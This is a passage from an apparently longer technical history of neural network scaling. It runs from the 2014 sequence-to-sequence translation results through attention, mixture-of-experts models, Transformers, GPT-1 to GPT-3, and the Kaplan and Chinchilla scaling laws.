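The choice of figure affects comparisons with later models. Using $4.0 \times 10^{19}$, OpenAI calculated that a Transformer in 2017 matched the 2014 result with 61 times less compute. If the 2014 figure were $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ and the Transformer's stayed the same, the factor would be about 17.

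### Results

The test was the English-to-French task of WMT'14, an annual translation competition.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One LSTM, source in normal order | 26.17 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues' attention model | 28.45 |
| One LSTM, source reversed | 30.59 |
| Two reversed LSTMs | 33.27 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five reversed LSTMs | 34.81 |
| Five reversed LSTMs, rescoring the baseline's candidates | 36.5 |
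| Best WMT'14 system | 37.0 |

A single LSTM scored 2.7 points below the phrase-based baseline. An ensemble of five, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training batches, beat the baseline by 1.5. Sutskever and colleagues called this the first time that a purely neural system had outperformed a phrase-based one on a large translation task by a sizeable margin. The best competition system, also phrase-based, was still 2.2 points ahead of the ensemble. The team scored all its own results and the baseline with the same script. A margin of 1.5 would mean little between papers that scored differently, since the competition's website gave the best system 35.8 instead of 37.0.

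For the rescoring result, the baseline proposed 1,000 translations of each sentence. The LSTMs computed a probability for each candidate, and the team averaged the logarithm of that probability with the baseline's own score. Weak and strong networks score similarly in rescoring because the baseline has already excluded most of the mistakes a weak network would make. The LSTM that read sentences in normal order reached 35.61 this way and the one that read them in reverse reached 35.85, although they were more than four points apart when they translated on their own.

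Sutskever and colleagues had expected the model to fail on long sentences, because it had to store each sentence in 8,000 numbers and other researchers had reported such failures with similar networks. Yet quality did not fall for sentences under 35 words, and it fell only slightly for the longest.

### What the results show about size

The paper includes no series of models that differ only in size, so it does not show how BLEU or perplexity changes as a network grows. Two of its comparisons come close to testing this.

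In the sequence-to-sequence model, each additional layer lowered perplexity by nearly 10%, so going from one layer to four would lower it by about a quarter. The three extra layers add only 48 million parameters, or 14%, to the 336 million the model would have with one layer. They increase training compute by about half and make the state four times as large. Sutskever and colleagues thought the larger state might explain the improvement. If so, the total parameter count contributed little, as with AlexNet, where halving the filters raised the error but barely changed the total.

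Sutskever, Vinyals and Le also used separate LSTMs to read the input and produce the output, although a single one could have done both. They did this partly because it added parameters with almost no extra computation, since each word still passes through only one LSTM. They did not report how much the extra parameters helped.

The other comparison is between a single network and an ensemble of five, which has 1.9 billion parameters in total and takes five times the compute to train. Adding a second network raised BLEU by 2.7 points, and adding three more raised it by another 1.5. The extra compute improved the score, but averaging works by cancelling errors that the networks do not share, so the result does not show how a single network of 1.9 billion parameters would have performed. Five networks with a beam of two reached 34.50 and used less compute to translate than one network with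 a beam of twelve, which reached 30.59.

Unlike both of these, reversing the source words added no parameters, data or computation. Test perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7, about as much as two additional layers would have achieved, and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. (The results table has 26.17 for the unreversed model.) With either starting figure, the BLEU gain was slightly larger than the gain from training four more networks.

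Sutskever and colleagues could not fully explain why reversing the source sentence helped, but they had a good guess. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in the same order. Without reversal, every source word is ten steps away from its counterpart. With reversal, the distances are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. The average is still ten, but the first few pairs are now very close together. The model can learn the connection between those pairs early in training and extend it to the more distant ones. Reversal helped most with long sentences, although the team had expected it to help with the beginning of a translation and harm the end.

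Reversal, like the ReLU in AlexNet, probably mattered because it let a large network learn, which supports the case for scale. Even so, the paper is weak evidence about size in particular. Its strongest result is about generality, since a network with no phrase tables or rules about French outperformed a standard system designed for translation. The network was also much larger than its closest predecessor, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's model. Epoch AI estimates that model's training compute at $9.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, and one of the 2014 LSTMs used more than 200 times as much. But the LSTM also kept the word order that the earlier model lost, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of method either.

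Ten years later, the same conference, by then called NeurIPS, gave the paper a Test of Time award. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) praised it for establishing the encoder-decoder design but did not mention size. By then the paper had been cited more than 27,000 times.

### The argument that success is guaranteed

The paper is known as a statement about scale because of the reasoning around it. Sutskever claimed when he presented the work at the conference in December 2014 that a big dataset and a big network together guarantee success. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) adapted Sutskever's slides for a course in *Success is the only possible outcome*. They write under the heading "Success is guaranteed" that the network, the labelled data and the spending on GPUs must each be "large enough", though the exact wording may be their own.

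The introduction to the paper already has the core of the argument. If some setting of a large network's parameters gives good results, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le wrote, training "will find these parameters and solve the problem", provided that the labelled data contain enough information to determine them. The blog post of January 2015 fills in the steps, beginning with Sutskever's comparison between a ten-layer network and fast human vision:

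1. People can do many difficult tasks in the time a neuron takes to fire ten times.
2. Each layer can do the work of one firing, so a large ten-layer network can do any such task if its parameters are right.
3. The network does not have to be impossibly large, because the brain is not.
4. Given enough labelled examples, a network that does well on its training data also does well on new data.
5. Gradient descent, the method of small corrections, finds parameters that do well on the training data.

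The first step holds for recognising a face or a spoken word, but not obviously for translation, which takes a person several seconds per sentence. The LSTM also takes far more than ten steps, updating its state over fifty times for an average training pair of 25 English and 29 French words. The argument from fast perception therefore does not cover the result Sutskever was presenting. One could apply it to each word separately, since reading a word is quick, but that would not show whether a fixed list of numbers can hold a whole sentence. The team had expected this to fail, but training the model showed that it worked.

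On the second step, Sutskever conceded that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, but he thought they might also be much less powerful. If imitating one firing took five layers, imitating ten would take fifty, far more than anyone could train in 2014. He had better evidence that shallow networks are powerful in themselves. A network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort $N$ numbers of $N$ bits each, and he trained a small one to sort ten 6-bit numbers. This evidence makes the second step plausible for many tasks but doesn't prove it for any particular one.

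The comparison with the brain in the third step rules out the need for a network of exponential size, such as one with a unit for every possible input. This is an advantage over methods that succeed only by memorising every case. But the network might still have to be as large as the brain, which was far too large to build at the time, so the argument could not show that a sufficient network would fit on eight GPUs. Sutskever admitted in the same post that nobody can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem unless one has already solved a similar problem.

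He supported the fourth step with a calculation. Computers store each parameter in 32 bits, so $N$ parameters allow at most $2^{32N}$ different networks. Under a theorem he credited to Leslie Valiant, roughly stated, training error and test error are close for all of these networks once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of the number of networks by a small constant factor. Overfitting should therefore nearly vanish with more than about $32N$ examples, or $4N$ if only four bits of each parameter matter.

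For the translation model, $4N$ is 1.5 billion examples, but the team had 12 million sentence pairs. Even counting every French word as an example gives only 348 million, fewer than one per parameter. AlexNet had one photograph for every 50 parameters. Both networks worked well on new data, so the amount of data the theorem gives is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem cannot explain why these networks generalised, and it is a poor guide to how much data is enough.

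The claim is also limited to labeled examples. In 2015 Sutskever called learning without labels "completely mysterious". Translation suited his argument partly because human translators had already produced millions of matched sentences.

The argument depends most on its last step, which has the least theoretical support. Finding the best parameters is NP-hard even for some networks with three hidden units, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Sutskever answered that gradient descent still works on problems that occur in practice. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes him as saying that year that no theorem implies it should. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on talks by Sutskever and Google's Jeff Dean, records both admitting that the excitement rested on empirical evidence.

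Sutskever himself gave a counterexample, the parity task, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Suitable parameters certainly exist for 31 bits, because one hidden layer of 31 units is enough. The first unit switches on if there is at least one 1, the second if there are at least two, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts them. Labelled examples are easy to generate and practically unlimited. He trained networks to solve parity for 25 and 29 bits but never succeeded for 31. He did not claim that it was impossible, and wondered whether larger starting values would have helped.

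His explanation was that training begins with the most obvious correlations between input and output, builds units that detect them, and uses those units to find subtler ones. Training cannot start this way on parity, because no single bit correlates with the answer. If this is right, gradient descent succeeds on tasks where learning easy patterns helps it find harder ones, and vision, speech and translation are such tasks. People cannot judge the parity of 31 bits at a glance either, so parity is not among the tasks that the first step describes. The failure still shows that training may not find good parameters even when they exist and data is plentiful.

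The LSTM that read English in normal order is harder to reconcile with a guarantee, because it was trained on the task in question. It had the same layers, number of parameters and sentences as the reversed one, but ended more than four BLEU points lower. Most likely, parameters nearly as good existed for the normal order too and training did not find them, though nobody proved that they existed. If they did not, the order of the input decides whether a network of 384 million parameters can translate well, which is no easier to reconcile with a guarantee.

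The words "large enough" make the guarantee hard to refute, because defenders of a network that fails can always answer that it needed more parameters or more data. Sutskever did not always put the claim so strongly. In the post, he concluded that a large, deep network will "probably" solve the problem or come close. In the interview with Beyer later that year, he repeated that success is almost certain, but he also made the weaker claim that the solution may not be perfect but will be better than anything possible without deep learning. Translation in 2014 did not meet even that weaker standard, since the best phrase-based system still outperformed the LSTMs when they worked alone. Turning the guarantee into a prediction would have required naming in advance the network size and amount of data that would close the gap, and neither the paper nor the post includes these figures.

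## From translation models to large language models, 2014 to 2020

The 2014 translation model predicted each word from the words before it, and a single training signal adjusted all its parameters, from input to output. GPT-3 works the same way. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers replaced most of the rest of the design, largely because it limited the size of the networks and the length of the texts they could handle. The two main limits were that the model had to fit a whole sentence into one list of numbers and process words one after another.

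### One list of numbers for a whole sentence

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that representing every sentence with a list of fixed length was a bottleneck. They trained a plain encoder-decoder, which represented each sentence with 1,000 numbers, and a version with attention on the same English and French text. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the plain model scored 17.82 BLEU and the attention model 26.75. The plain model got much worse as sentences grew longer, but the attention model did not, even beyond 50 words. When translating a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", the plain model began well but ended by referring to the patient's "state of health".

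Attention keeps a separate list of numbers, $h_j$, for every source word $j$. Before the decoder writes word $i$ of the translation, a small network compares the decoder's state with each $h_j$ and produces a score $e_{ij}$. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the lists:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

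Suppose the decoder has translated "She likes apples" as far as "Elle", and the scores are 1 for "she", 3 for "likes" and 0 for "apples". Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. If the lists for the three words are (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the weighted average is (0.27, 3.42), which is close to the list for "likes". The decoder uses this average to predict "aime", then computes new scores for the next word. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which French word goes with which English one.

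Bahdanau and colleagues' encoder stores 2,000 numbers per word, so the amount it stores grows with the length of the sentence, reaching 100,000 numbers for 50 words. A plain recurrent model can store more only if its layers get wider, and doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its parameters.

The experiment probably exaggerates the bottleneck for single sentences. The attention model's encoder had twice as many units as the plain model's. Sutskever and colleagues' LSTM had no attention, but with a fixed list of 8,000 numbers and reversed input, it coped with long sentences and scored 30.59. Bahdanau and colleagues' attention model scored 28.45 after longer training, though its smaller vocabulary lowered its score on rare words. A fixed list would have been a much bigger obstacle for whole pages of text.

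### Larger recurrent networks

Attention did not replace the LSTM at first. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs only to predict the next word of English news, not to translate. This was much like training the decoder of Sutskever and colleagues alone, since they had described it as essentially a language model with the source sentence as an extra input.

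The text was a benchmark of about 800 million words that Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) had introduced in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. Their 5-gram model had a perplexity of 67.6. The best single model before 2016 had reached 51.3. It combined a recurrent network with a huge table of word sequences and had 20 billion parameters in all.

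Jozefowicz and colleagues found that widening a single LSTM layer from 512 units to 1,024 and then 2,048 lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 48.2 and then 43.7. The total parameter count rose only from 820 to 830 million, because almost all the parameters were in tables for a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Their best network had two layers of 8,192 units, the most that fitted in a GPU's memory, and reached a perplexity of 30.0 with about a twentieth of the previous record holder's parameters.

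Method mattered here too. Dropout alone lowered one model's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2. At each training step, the team also scored the correct word against 8,192 randomly drawn words instead of the full vocabulary, which cut the arithmetic for scoring about a hundredfold. Scoring the full vocabulary had used more than half the computation in the 2014 model. Even so, the best result took three weeks of training on 32 GPUs.

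Google then built a recurrent network for its translation service, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016). It used eight LSTM layers to read the source text and eight to write the translation, with attention between them. In the team's experience, plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. To train deeper stacks, they used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give the correction signal a direct route back. They also split rare words into fragments, which eliminated most unknown words with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces. Because the vocabulary tables were much smaller, the system had only 278 million parameters, compared with 384 million in the 2014 model.

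On the 2014 English-French test, single networks averaged 38.95 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. An ensemble of eight reached 41.16 after extra training by reinforcement learning to raise BLEU directly. That extra training added 0.8 points but did not improve human ratings of the translations, which were 4.46 out of 6 before it and 4.44 after. Raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87 and human translators 4.82.

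Wu and colleagues also claimed 60% fewer errors than Google's existing phrase-based service, but they based this on raters' scores rather than a count of errors. For English to French, raters gave the old service 4.93, the new system 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 64% of the gap between the old service and human translators. The test sentences were short, isolated ones from Wikipedia and news sites. Still, the new system, trained on internal data at least a hundred times larger than the public set, was a large improvement on a working product.

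### Parameters without extra computation

In these networks, a larger recurrent layer meant more arithmetic for every word. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, broke that link with a mixture of experts. Between two LSTM layers they placed thousands of small networks, the experts, and a gating network that picks a few of them for each word. The output is

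$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i\, E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ its weight. The weight is zero for all but the chosen experts, so the others need no computation. With a million parameters in each expert and four experts active, a model can hold billions of parameters and use about four million of them in this layer for any one word.

Without a penalty for uneven use, the gating network keeps selecting the same experts, because those experts train faster and are then selected even more. In one test without the penalty, the busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. Adding the penalty balanced the load and lowered perplexity to about 35.6.

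Shazeer and colleagues then varied the number of experts while holding computation at about 8 million multiplications and additions per word. On the 800-million-word benchmark, going from 4 experts to 4,096 lowered perplexity by 24%, although the gains shrank beyond a billion parameters. On 100 billion words of news, the gains continued up to 68 billion parameters, where perplexity was 39% lower than for an LSTM with equal computation. Perplexity rose at 137 billion parameters, possibly because each word used too small a share of the network. Extra parameters helped less when training stopped after 10 billion words.

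In translation, a version with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.56, 1.3 points above the score Shazeer and colleagues list for Google's system, with less than half the computation per word. In another case, the bigger model was worse. These results are good evidence that parameters are useful even without more computation per word, and that the useful number depends on the amount of data.

### One word after another

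All these models still contained LSTMs. An LSTM's state after word 30 depends on its state after word 29, so the updates must happen in order, even in training, when the whole text is already available. A GPU could do the arithmetic for every position at once, but much of it sits idle waiting for the previous state. Engineers can process many sentences in parallel, but memory limits how many, especially if the sentences are long.

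Researchers can also put each layer on its own GPU, so that a higher layer starts on the first word while the one below moves on to the second. Wu and colleagues spread each copy of their network over eight GPUs this way and trained twelve copies together, using 96 GPUs for six days. Reading a sentence in both directions gives better context, but the next layer cannot start until both readings are complete, so they did it only in the bottom layer.

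Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether. In their Transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, including attention between tokens of the same text, known as self-attention. The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three sets of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. To score token B for token A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length, $d_k$. The scores become weights as before, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For all tokens together,

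$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ belongs to one token, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. If the lists have four numbers and a query gives totals of 2, 6 and 0 with three keys, dividing by 2 gives 1, 3 and 0, the scores from the earlier example. Without the division the middle weight would be 0.98 instead of 0.84. With longer lists the weights would come so close to 0 or 1 that training could hardly change them.

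Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel with separate parameters (eight in the standard model), then passes every token through a small feed-forward network. Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so the model starts by adding position-specific numbers to each token.

Each layer takes its inputs only from the layer below, so it can compute all positions at once. During training, the decoder's input already includes the next word, so without a safeguard the model could copy that word instead of predicting it. A mask prevents this by setting the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the third token in the example came later in the text, the other two would have weights of 0.12 and 0.88. With the mask, a single pass over 1,000 tokens can train 1,000 predictions together. Generating new text is still sequential, because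 the model needs each token before it can predict the next.

The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. For $n$ tokens, each represented by a list of $d$ numbers, a self-attention layer needs on the order of $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer $nd^2$. Self-attention therefore needs fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than each list has numbers. With 30 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, the difference is a factor of about 17. Self-attention also connects any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are. Reversing the source sentence had helped in 2014 by shortening a few of these distances, but self-attention makes this unnecessary.

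The larger of two Transformers, with 213 million parameters, scored 41.8 on the English-French test after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, a small fraction of the computation used for earlier records. Google's ensemble of eight networks had scored 41.16. Differences in scoring could explain that gap, but the Transformer was a single network. The smaller Transformer scored 38.1. On English to German, with 4.5 million sentence pairs instead of 36 million, the larger model beat the smaller one by only 1.1 points. That fits the finding that size helps more with more data, although Vaswani and colleagues also trained the larger model for three times as many steps.

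### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT ("generative pre-trained Transformer") models used only the Transformer's decoder, the half that generates text. GPT-1, from 2018, had roughly 100 million parameters, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it as a 12-layer decoder. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in thousands of books, then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. The same network could serve many tasks with hardly any change to its architecture.

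Without the encoder, the model no longer needed translated sentence pairs. It could train on ordinary text, where the right answer to every prediction is the token that comes next. Text had also given Banko and Brill labels that no one had to add by hand in 2001. Sutskever's 2014 argument had depended on labelled data, and ordinary text supplied a practically unlimited amount of it.

Fine-tuning still took thousands of labelled examples for each new task, sometimes hundreds of thousands. With GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI tried to avoid the need for labelled examples by putting the task into the text and having the model continue it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). It could translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had tried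 to filter out other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. But it was far behind fine-tuned systems, and correctly answered only 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

### GPT-3 and the comparison of eight sizes

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged for GPT-3, apart from restricting attention in alternate layers to nearby tokens, and made the model more than 100 times larger. At 175 billion parameters it was ten times the size of any earlier dense language model. (The mixture of experts of 2017 had come close, but used only a tiny part of its parameters for each word.)

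*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 mainly by few-shot prompting. The prompt typically contains 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change, so it learns from the examples only while processing the prompt. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). On the Natural Questions benchmark, GPT-3 scored 14.6% without examples and 29.9% with them.

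Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 to isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 also differed in their training data. The versions had 0.125, 0.35, 0.76, 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources. Neither the work on AlexNet nor the work on the 2014 translation model isolated size this well.

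The control is not perfect. Larger models were trained with bigger batches, so the smallest made about 600,000 updates and the largest about 94,000, at a tenth of the smallest model's learning rate. These are normal adjustments for size and probably matter little. More importantly, because the number of tokens was fixed, training compute rose about 1,400-fold along with the parameters, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more parameters from that of more compute.

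Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with size, and faster when the prompt contained examples. The average covers very different patterns:

- On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, scores climbed smoothly to 71.2%. The best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up in 21 million documents, had 68.0%.
- On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, extra size helped only a little.
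- On the hard inference questions of ANLI, every version below 175 billion parameters was close to guessing, and only the largest did better.
- WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest model scored 49.4%, no better than a coin toss.

Arithmetic improved abruptly at the largest model size. The largest model was reliable at two-digit sums and usually right with three digits, while the 13-billion-parameter version was far worse. The jump may look sharper than it is, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next one down, while every other model is less than three times the size of the one below it.

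Before GPT-3, other researchers had argued that enlarging language models was bringing diminishing returns. They cited LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, where doubling from 8 to 17 billion parameters had added only 1.5 points. GPT-3 added another 8 points without examples in its prompt, or about 2.4 per doubling. The models' training data also differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but there was no sign of a slowdown. With examples in its prompt, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the earlier 17-billion-parameter model.

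Brown and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on the 2014 English-French test. Given 64 example translations in its prompt, it scored 32.6, between a single LSTM from 2014 (30.59) and the ensemble of five (34.81). The scoring differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. GPT-3 used about 140,000 times the training compute of one of those LSTMs to reach a similar score, but it was not built for translation, and only 7% of its training text was in languages other than English. It scored much higher, 39.2, when translating from French to English. A general model thus needed far more compute to match a specialised one on a single well-defined task, and the benefit of its scale was the number of different tasks it could attempt.

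Two doubts remain about what GPT-3's scores measure. Some test questions stayed in the training data because of a programming error, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues checked each benchmark and found little effect on most, but marked a few results as suspect. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training data. For translation, recognition seems more likely, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to learn French from.

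The main models from 2014 to 2020 compare as follows. BLEU scores are for the 2014 English-French test.

| Year | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence LSTM | 0.38 | 12 million sentence pairs | BLEU 34.8 with five networks |
| 2016 | Large LSTM language model | 1.04 | 0.8 billion words | Perplexity 30.0, previously 51.3 |
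| 2016 | Google's translation system | 0.28 | 36 million sentence pairs | BLEU 38.95 with one network |
| 2017 | Mixture of experts | 68 (137 did worse) | 100 billion words | Perplexity 39% lower at equal computation |
| 2017 | Transformer, larger version | 0.21 | 36 million sentence pairs | BLEU 41.8 with one network |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | about 0.1 | Thousands of books | One layout for many tasks, after fine-tuning |
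| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 | 40 GB of web text | Some ability at tasks without fine-tuning |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 300 billion tokens | Competitive with fine-tuned models on some tasks |

Developers have since replaced all of these with newer models, which they train further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Most of the newer models are Transformers, and many are mixtures of experts.

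### Whether GPT descends from the 2014 model

There is a case for reading the table as a single line of development from the 2014 model to GPT-3. Bahdanau and colleagues devised attention to fix a weakness in the encoder-decoder. Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer for translation and kept the division into encoder and decoder, and GPT uses only the decoder half. Of the 2014 model's creators, Vinyals and Le also worked on Google's translation system, and Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

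Predicting the next word is much older than 2014. N-gram models did it by counting how often sequences of words appeared in text. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted a word from the few before it and learned a list of numbers for each word in the process. Sutskever had worked on generating text with a recurrent network in 2011. A GPT model has no source sentence and no encoder, so its training task is closer to that of these earlier language models than to that of a translation system.

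Brown and colleagues trace GPT-3's background through transfer learning, the reuse of what a network learned on one task for another. Researchers first fed word vectors, lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, into separate networks for each task. They next pre-trained recurrent networks that took context into account, and finally whole language models that they could fine-tune directly. The important change in this history is from training a network for one task, as with the 2014 model, to training it once for many.

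Both accounts are partly accurate, because the architecture came mostly from translation research, while the training objective and pre-training came from elsewhere. The encoder did not prevent models from growing. Google's T5, published in 2019, kept both the encoder and the decoder and had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2.

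## Scaling laws and what they predict

Sutskever argued that a large enough network must succeed, but he did not specify how large. Scaling laws help to estimate this, though mostly as the size needed to reach a given loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute.

The scaling hypothesis holds that enlarging known kinds of model, with more data and compute, is enough to make them far more capable. People often cite scaling laws as evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much abilities improve as loss falls. The hypothesis could be wrong even if the laws are right, since a lower loss need not bring much gain in any particular ability.

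### Power laws in translation, text, images and speech

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which the error is proportional to $x^{-b}$, where $x$ is a quantity such as the amount of data and $b$ is a fixed exponent. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by $10^{-b}$, whether the increase is from one million examples to ten million or from one billion to ten billion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a larger $b$ makes the line steeper.

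Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for such lines in four fields. They divided each training set into portions, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each portion. The work used about 50 years of GPU time.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
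|---|---|---|---|
| German-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Recognising images | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |

The exponents are not strictly comparable, because they depend on the measure used. For the same image networks, the exponent was 0.488 with top-5 error. The other exponents are all well below the 0.5 or 1 that most earlier theory had predicted, so adding data helped much less than theorists expected.

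The translation model closely resembled the 2014 model, with an LSTM encoder and decoder connected by attention. When Hestness and colleagues kept its size fixed at 17 or 48 million parameters, the error levelled off as the data grew. The error followed a straight line over a longer range only when they also made the model larger.

Better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. In word prediction, two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a different kind of recurrent network had almost the same exponent, although their losses differed. On the largest portions of data, results were often worse than the line predicted. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign that they had tuned the training badly, and for the word models, more tuning brought the loss down to the line or just above it. Retuning is sensible, but it makes a scaling law hard to refute, since researchers can blame any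 shortfall on tuning.

These curves related error to the amount of data, with a new model size chosen for each amount, so a developer could not use them to predict how a given model would perform on a given dataset. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) raised this objection and fitted error to model size and data size together.

### The 2020 laws for Transformers

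Kaplan and colleagues did the same for Transformer language models and added training compute. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the vocabulary tables, and they varied the dataset from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found three power laws:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{2.7 \times 10^{28}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

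Each formula applies when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance. The third also assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. For Transformers of a given size, depth mattered much only at the extremes, although Sutskever had regarded it in 2015 as the source of a network's power. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text as well as Transformers but fell behind on later ones.

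An exponent of 0.05 is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. If the loss was 3, it is now 2.67, and perplexity falls from 20 to 14.5. To halve the loss, compute must rise by a factor $k$ for which $k^{-0.05} = 1/2$, so

$$k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

The law therefore describes steady progress and steeply diminishing returns at once.

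The power laws also cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and loss therefore has a floor above zero, which the formulas leave out. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own laws eventually contradict each other. Under their division of compute, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually gives a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this happens at around $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, published later the same year, used more than a third of that compute.

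### The 2022 formula

Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly to train larger models. In their fits, the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times the compute called for a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. Larger models learned more from each token, and the most efficient use of compute was to stop training while the loss was still about 10% above its eventual level. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

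Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were far too large for their data. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In the method that is easiest to picture, they fixed a budget, trained models of many sizes with it and plotted loss against size. Small models end with a high loss because they lack capacity, and large ones because the budget runs out after too few tokens. The best size is the one with the lowest loss. Across nine budgets, that size grew as $C^{0.49}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

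The third method fitted a formula to all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the floor, the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the cost of having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the cost of training on only $D$ tokens. No increase in size can reduce the third term.

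These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper had added to the error. The refitted formula has $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, and it agrees with the other two methods.

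For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.01. Limited parameters add 0.059 to the loss (the second term), and limited data adds 0.132 (the third), more than twice as much. These figures apply to a model of GPT-3's size trained on the same number of tokens, not to GPT-3 itself, which used a different vocabulary and different text from the models used to fit the formula.

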